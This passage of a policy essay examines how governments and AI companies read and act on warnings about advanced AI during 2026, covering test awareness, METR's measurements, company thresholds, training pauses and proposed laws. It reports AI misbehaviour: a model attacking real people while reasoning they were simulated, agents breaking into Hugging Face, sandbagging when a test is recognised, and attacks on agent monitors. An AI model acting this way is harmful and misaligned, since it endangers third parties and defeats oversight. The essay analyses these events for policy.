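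Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, although a model's reasoning can complicate the interpretation. In an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real.

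Test awareness can also distort measures of capability, if a model does worse than it could when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two such limitations: the company may be underestimating its models' hidden abilities and how common test awareness is.

### DeepSeek's R1

Some surprises about AI come from mistaken assumptions rather than secrecy. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that solved mathematics and programming problems about as well as OpenAI's best public model of the time. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Langan Riekhof and Lin call the release a strategic shock to American policymakers because it overturned their assumption that China could not produce advanced, competitive AI at scale.

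The evidence against that assumption was public. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024, with scores close to those of OpenAI's first reasoning model. In December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical report. Anyone could download and test V3. Researchers who followed this work could still be surprised by details, but they had little reason to be shocked that a Chinese company was near the frontier.

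Schelling's poverty of expectations, together with a simpler problem of communication, fits the DeepSeek case better than noise or concealment. No competing evidence showed that DeepSeek was far behind, and the company did not hide its preparations as Japan did. But the people who read technical reports were mostly not the people who made policy towards China, and the two groups seldom talked. An official could have learned most of what mattered by asking a researcher in December which Chinese models were worth worrying about.

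Some of the alarm that followed was also mistaken. Many commentators repeated a figure from the V3 report and said DeepSeek had built its model for under $6 million. According to the report, that figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The same gap between readers and researchers led people first to underestimate the company and then to exaggerate how cheaply it had worked.

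### The case for less alarm

Sceptics can accept all these measurements and still doubt that they amount to a warning. METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and much valuable work is messier. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, making the recent gain look too large, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The incidents also happened under unusual conditions. In the four cases that Anthropic examined, its models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards of its released products, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

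In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of a capability from its use, and argue that laws, habits, organisations and the need for safety slow its use. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. On this view, a government can see a capability clearly and still have years to prepare for its effects on security.

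Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a country safely destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. He argues that nobody could rehearse such an attack realistically, and that the defender could use decoys or move weapons unpredictably. He worries more that AGI would help small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

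The slow-adoption argument is strong for hospitals, courts and armies, but weaker where the developer is also the user. Anthropic can use its models in its own research without waiting for other organisations to change, and METR's assessment suggests that it has done so. Organisations can also be harmed by AI without adopting it, as Hugging Face was by OpenAI's agents. Slow adoption may even increase the harm if attackers take up new tools quickly and defenders do not. AI adoption has also been faster than the older examples suggest. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that most American homes lacked electric light until almost 70 years after Edison developed his bulb, whereas language models spread around the world within a few years.

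### Whether anyone will sound an agreed alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2017 that people should not expect a clear signal that AGI is near. His essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. Three-quarters of people who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving, as they might with smoke alone.

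Yudkowsky expected no equivalent of a fire alarm for AGI. Experts can be badly wrong even about their own work. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky predicted that people would argue about what each impressive AI result meant, and that they would still be arguing when AGI arrived.

The events of 2026 support much of this. Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, and much more important than the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that other people were surprised. METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence.

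Anthropic had tried to set up a warning in advance. According to Cotra, its safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

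Yudkowsky looks less right about embarrassment. In September the head of Anthropic called publicly for slower progress, and the head of OpenAI supported giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, so people who worry about advanced AI no longer have to fear that nobody respectable agrees with them. His prediction is also hard to refute, because any alarm that some people dispute can count as no alarm. There may be no agreed alarm for AGI partly because AGI has no agreed definition. With a narrower claim, such as that AI has doubled the pace of research at a particular company, people at least have something to measure.

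### Measurements that would reduce the ambiguity

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because governments may misjudge what their rivals can do. She suggests that a faster, more transparent race could therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies that speed makes companies cut corners. Transparency does not require speed, however, and several measurements would make AI capability clearer at any pace.

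| Measurement | Uncertainty it would reduce | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Regular scores for unreleased models, on the same tests as public ones | Whether internal progress is faster than it looks | Companies fear helping rivals |
| Harder and messier tasks, including some that no model can yet do | Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work | Such tasks are expensive to write and grade |
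| Trials that assign similar projects at random to newer or older models | How much AI speeds up research | Staff may resist using the older model |
| Matched tests in which only the signs of a test differ | How far test awareness changes behaviour | A model may notice both |
| The dates on which each incident happened, came to light and reached those affected | Whether incidents are rising or only detection is improving | Companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity |
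| Planted misbehaviour that monitors should catch | How many real cases monitors miss | Real cases may look different |

The first measurement may be easier to obtain than the redactions suggest. METR published its estimate of 1.9 even though Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind its conclusions. Companies could release a single index figure every few months, since it reveals little about how they train their models.

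METR's progress report (2025) describes plans to study how benchmark scores relate to what models can do in practice. Matched tests will need convincing details, because inconsistent data or unrealistic software responses can reveal a test to a model (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Monitors also need testing. METR's *Updates* describe a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Repeating the exercise with a known number of planted cases would let OpenAI estimate how many real ones its monitors miss, and therefore how much reassurance to take from a month with few alerts.

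## Whether governments and AI companies act on warnings about AI

Better measurements of AI capability are useful only if somebody acts on them. In 2026 the leading AI companies issued many of the warnings and slowed some of their own work. The US government relied mostly on voluntary agreements, and by early December Congress had passed no law in response.

### Two arguments for acting before the evidence is complete

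Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, compares the AI incidents of summer 2026 with the signs before 11 September 2001. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she argues that institutions often have the signs of a coming disaster but cannot put them together convincingly enough to make anyone act. One of her examples is the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible. She thinks the incidents are easy to dismiss because none of them did serious harm.

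She writes of 2001 that "the information was there." Dahl would dispute this, since nobody in the government knew the date, targets or method. But there was a plot to uncover in 2001, while a future AI disaster may have no plan behind it. Officials who combine every existing report may therefore learn that the danger is growing without learning what will happen.

Easterly wants the federal government to convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese models. They would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signs and consider what the government should do now if it is true. After each meeting they would send one senior White House official a classified assessment that gives the evidence for and against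 each scenario. That official could order more government testing, call an emergency response or tell the president about the gravest risks. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or law. At CISA she had already brought competing companies together to share threat information with the government.

Regular meetings would help officials weigh small signs together, and an official who is personally accountable could not easily claim that nobody had warned him. But asking for the most dangerous explanation every week could wear him out. If the council described one new scenario a week, and each had a 1 per cent chance of coming true, about one would come true every two years, and the other hundred or so would look like false alarms. The council would need to give a probability for each scenario and agree beforehand what response each probability would justify.

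In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that the attacks of 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's foreign policy. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but mostly did not plan for the hardest consequences. Chorev and Predd think AI could force similar changes this decade, and want national security leaders to prepare whether or not those leaders expect rapid progress.

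The argument works well for planning, which costs little. Biden started planning for an invasion of Ukraine before he knew whether the intelligence was right. The argument is less helpful for choosing among expensive measures. Chorev and Predd expect that some ideas that seem unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight. They are probably right, but hindsight bias would make an idea look obvious after a crisis even if it had been a poor choice beforehand.

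### Warnings and responses in 2026

A response to a warning changes what somebody does about the danger, and several prominent events of 2026 were only further warnings. In June an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to slow automated AI development. In August a letter from OpenAI, Anthropic and others warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and companies (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). In September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models'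 capabilities more slowly.

OpenAI had already begun to respond. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, and described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

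The US government moved more hesitantly. *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.* (Easterly, 2026) recounts that in May President Trump was about to sign an executive order asking AI companies to submit new models for review before release, but dropped it hours before the ceremony because he thought it might hamper the private sector. He soon signed a similar order with a shorter review. Officials also had until 1 August to set a benchmark for the "covered frontier models" in Executive Order 14409. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that they appeared to miss the deadline. The White House later said it had finished the framework on time, but did not disclose its contents or who had reviewed it.

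In late September the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The administration then formed a task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, which is developing a process for reporting incidents. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA is missing from public discussion of the task force, which experts said could hamper work with the operators of critical infrastructure. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to go further and mandate safety standards and independent testing.

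California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit responds to harm that has already happened, though fear of further lawsuits may make companies more careful.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block both training and release. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The proposal is only a warning until a government enacts it, but Amodei also announced two steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. It would try a 14-day version of the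 waiting period, and it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improve its alignment.

The people who made most of these responses can also withdraw them.

| Response | What it changed | Who can undo it |
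|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Stopped some training in August and again in late September | OpenAI, which has ended both |
| Executive order on model review | Asks companies to submit new models before release | The president |
| White House accord | Commits companies to police themselves | Each company |
| Anthropic's waiting period and training delay | Postpones some uses of new models, and one training run | Anthropic |
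| California's lawsuit | May bring penalties or a change in OpenAI's practices | The state or the courts |

The most widely noticed effect of acting on warnings about AI was probably accidental. In November, Microsoft, several airlines and banks, and some government agencies suffered computer outages. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026), the cybersecurity specialist Adam Segal says that hackers had broken into some of the agencies, but that many of the company outages seem to have happened because engineers were rushing to repair flaws that AI had found, and the repairs broke other things. Repairing the flaws quickly was a sensible response to a warning, but it delayed flights and shut down email.

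### Thresholds set in advance

An AI company's capability threshold is meant to be a prearranged response. The company decides in advance what evidence would show that a model, or the company's research, has become more dangerous, and what it will do then. This should make it harder for managers to talk themselves out of acting when a profitable model is nearly ready. A threshold is useful only if the measurement arrives in time and the response reduces the danger.

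In August, OpenAI slowed model development before it was certain that a coming model, Astra, would reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the threshold among its reasons for slowing down.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is a doubling of the earlier pace, and the company can meet it by either observing the doubling or expecting it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. When Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, it relied on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. The day before,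 it had said that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about a trend.

There is good reason to let a company act on what it expects, because benchmark results lag behind the pace of research. If that pace doubles and the company takes four months to notice, it will make what used to be eight months of progress before it responds. Anthropic told investors in early November that it had previously recognized an acceleration only after it happened.

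Outsiders can hardly check Anthropic's forecast, because the company has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Readers have to take its word, much as European ministers had to take the US government's word about Ukraine in 2021.

Little followed the filing at first. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the decision, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Under its policy, the company plans at this stage to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans security research and more systematic tests of alignment. The policy includes more demanding measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary, and three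 new versions of it took effect between late April and early July 2026.

Anthropic's threshold gave early warning, but the response attached to it was weak. Amodei's measures of 30 November went further. He presented them as first steps towards the law he was proposing, and it is unclear whether the threshold influenced them.

These delays may have little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, estimates how far each would postpone two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the first by about two months and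 the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland says the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain and thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead while the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. The number of days gained doesn't measure everything the delay achieved. If thieves would otherwise have stolen the weights, six weeks of security work was worth far more than the two or three days gained.

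A compulsory waiting period has another advantage over a rule that lets officials block dangerous models. Lifland thinks officials who block models have to make disputed judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. With a waiting period, officials need only decide whether a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, without having to show that it is dangerous.

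### Whether anyone needs a warning shot

Some people expect governments to act once AI has caused a frightening but limited incident, and history offers some support for this. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a war, but it led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline the following year. In September 2026, after the summer's AI incidents, the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China. Congress passed a much stricter drug law in 1962, after thalidomide had injured thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. It was already considering a bill to regulate drug companies, so it did not have to start from nothing.

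Others doubt that a warning shot will come, or that anyone will heed it. Yudkowsky, for example, argues that there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. The Challenger disaster of 1986, which Easterly cites, is good evidence that warnings may go unheeded. Engineers at a contractor had warned that cold weather could damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters. The seals had also been damaged on earlier flights that landed safely, and managers had come to accept this as normal. Many governments also reacted slowly to COVID-19, even when they could see it filling hospitals abroad.

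Ignoring an incident can be reasonable. Suppose a sceptical official puts the chance of a much larger danger from AI at 10 per cent. He thinks an incident like the one at Hugging Face would happen 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real, but that careless testing would produce one 60 per cent of the time if it isn't. The incident should then raise his estimate only to about 14 per cent. Another official with the same initial estimate, who thought careless testing would produce such an incident only 10 per cent of the time, should raise his to 50 per cent. People can therefore reasonably disagree about whether an incident is a warning.

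Easterly and Lifland want action before an incident happens. Easterly expects governments to hold hearings and impose rules after a disaster, and wants them to make those decisions now. She cites Fukushima, where several analyses had predicted, without a smaller accident to learn from, that a large tsunami could overwhelm the nuclear plant's defences. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

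In late 2026, cryptographers gave a small example of acting early. Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards intended for the coming decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so no secrets were in immediate danger. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that specialists formed an emergency review group anyway. The group required few resources to create, and its members will be better prepared if somebody finds a faster version of the attack.

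The events of 2026 suggest that an incident can prompt a quick response from the company responsible but is less likely to produce a law. OpenAI slowed its training within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, while Washington produced an accord and a task force. Legislators might move faster after a worse incident if they already had a workable bill, as they did with thalidomide. An incident may also lead officials to fix the wrong problem. After a cyberattack by AI agents, they are likely to think first about repairing software, which would do little to stop a model from deceiving its developers.

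### How AI differs from a surprise attack

A company or country that slows its AI research in response to a warning may let a rival overtake it, whereas an alert at Pearl Harbor would not have helped Japan. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic as telling investors in its October filing that it will not slow down alone, apart from admitting evaluators, and that it will lose to its rivals if AI does not help improve its models. A month later, however, Anthropic took two further steps alone, both small.

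A pause is less effective if a rival keeps going. In the earlier example, the response cost 1 and the possible loss was 20. If a joint pause averts half of the loss, the threshold for acting is 10 per cent, but if one company pausing alone averts only a tenth, its threshold is 50 per cent. Every company might think the danger 30 per cent likely, refuse to pause alone, and sincerely ask the government to make them all pause. In strategic surprise theory, leaders usually fail to act because they doubt the warning or dislike its consequences. Here they could accept the warning completely and still do nothing, because nobody can make their rivals pause too.

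The same problem exists between countries. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. A domestic law would therefore reduce the risk, but probably not enough, and he thinks an agreement with China is likely to be necessary.

AI companies are also unusual warners because they can act on their own warnings. Unlike Zeira, who could not call off the Egyptian attack, Anthropic and OpenAI can stop training their own models, so a listener may reasonably ask why they don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to stay ahead and set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices when it leads.

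David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. He would be right about a law that covered every model, but the plan is for companies at the frontier, so his objection depends on how legislators define them. A waiting period would also burden Anthropic more than a business that never builds frontier models. Sacks's charge is about motive, which cannot show whether the danger is real.

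The companies have also damaged their own standing. Amodei met Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about them on 8 October and published an account the next evening. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that one official complained Anthropic had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete. Curi found politicians of both parties tired of executives who promise prosperity and predict catastrophe, sometimes at the same event. Meyer's research on persuasive warnings would predict this reception, because officials distrust both the messengers and their timing.

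Amodei's second essay had some support outside Anthropic. Lifland supports most of its proposals, and on the same day the heads of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) is therefore too sweeping when it reports that the essay met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Finally, some harm from AI might leave no chance to recover. The United States learned from Pearl Harbor and won at Midway six months later. If people permanently lost control of advanced AI, nobody could correct the mistake. Such a large possible loss is a strong reason to act on a lower probability. But the same reasoning would justify acting on almost any claim of permanent catastrophe, however weak the evidence. It also does not settle which action to take. Amodei worries about authoritarian states gaining powerful AI first,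 and that could be permanent too. A leader has to compare the probabilities of these two outcomes, and no historical record gives either of them.

### Telling a gap from a decision to wait

A government that has decided to wait should be able to say what evidence it is waiting for. It might want to see whether outside evaluators confirm Anthropic's figures, or whether incidents continue under the new safeguards. If officials write this down and revise their policy when the evidence arrives, they are making a reasoned choice, even if it turns out badly. There is a warning-response gap if they ask for more evidence but do nothing to collect it, or raise their demands each time somebody meets them.

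Trump's decision in May looks deliberate, because he gave a reason for dropping the first order and soon signed a milder one. His reason does not explain why the government neglected less burdensome measures. Publishing the benchmark for frontier models and giving CISA a clear role in the task force would hardly burden the private sector. A simple rule for reporting incidents should have been easy too, but in late October companies still found the government's process confusing. Doubts about the danger from AI are a poor excuse for these omissions, since reporting and testing would help resolve those doubts. The refusal to pause AI development is harder to judge, because a pause would be expensive and might achieve little if only one country did it.

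It would be revealing to compare the companies' private estimates with their public ones, and their lobbying with their speeches. A company that wants a binding law should support a specific bill even when it restricts that company's own next model. Anthropic made its position harder to read in the autumn when it proposed a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step it had broadly opposed, and one of its senior officials later retracted parts of the proposal. If a company raises a threshold as a model approaches it, or weakens the response it triggers, without new evidence that the danger is smaller, the threshold is not restraining the company.

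Congress can also provide a test of whether governments act on warnings about AI. The balance of power there is about to shift, and calls for new restrictions are growing. If Congress holds hearings on a waiting period, questions evaluators who have seen the redacted evidence, and votes the idea down for stated reasons, it will have made a decision. If the bill never reaches a vote and members keep saying they need to know more, they will have neither collected the evidence nor addressed the danger.
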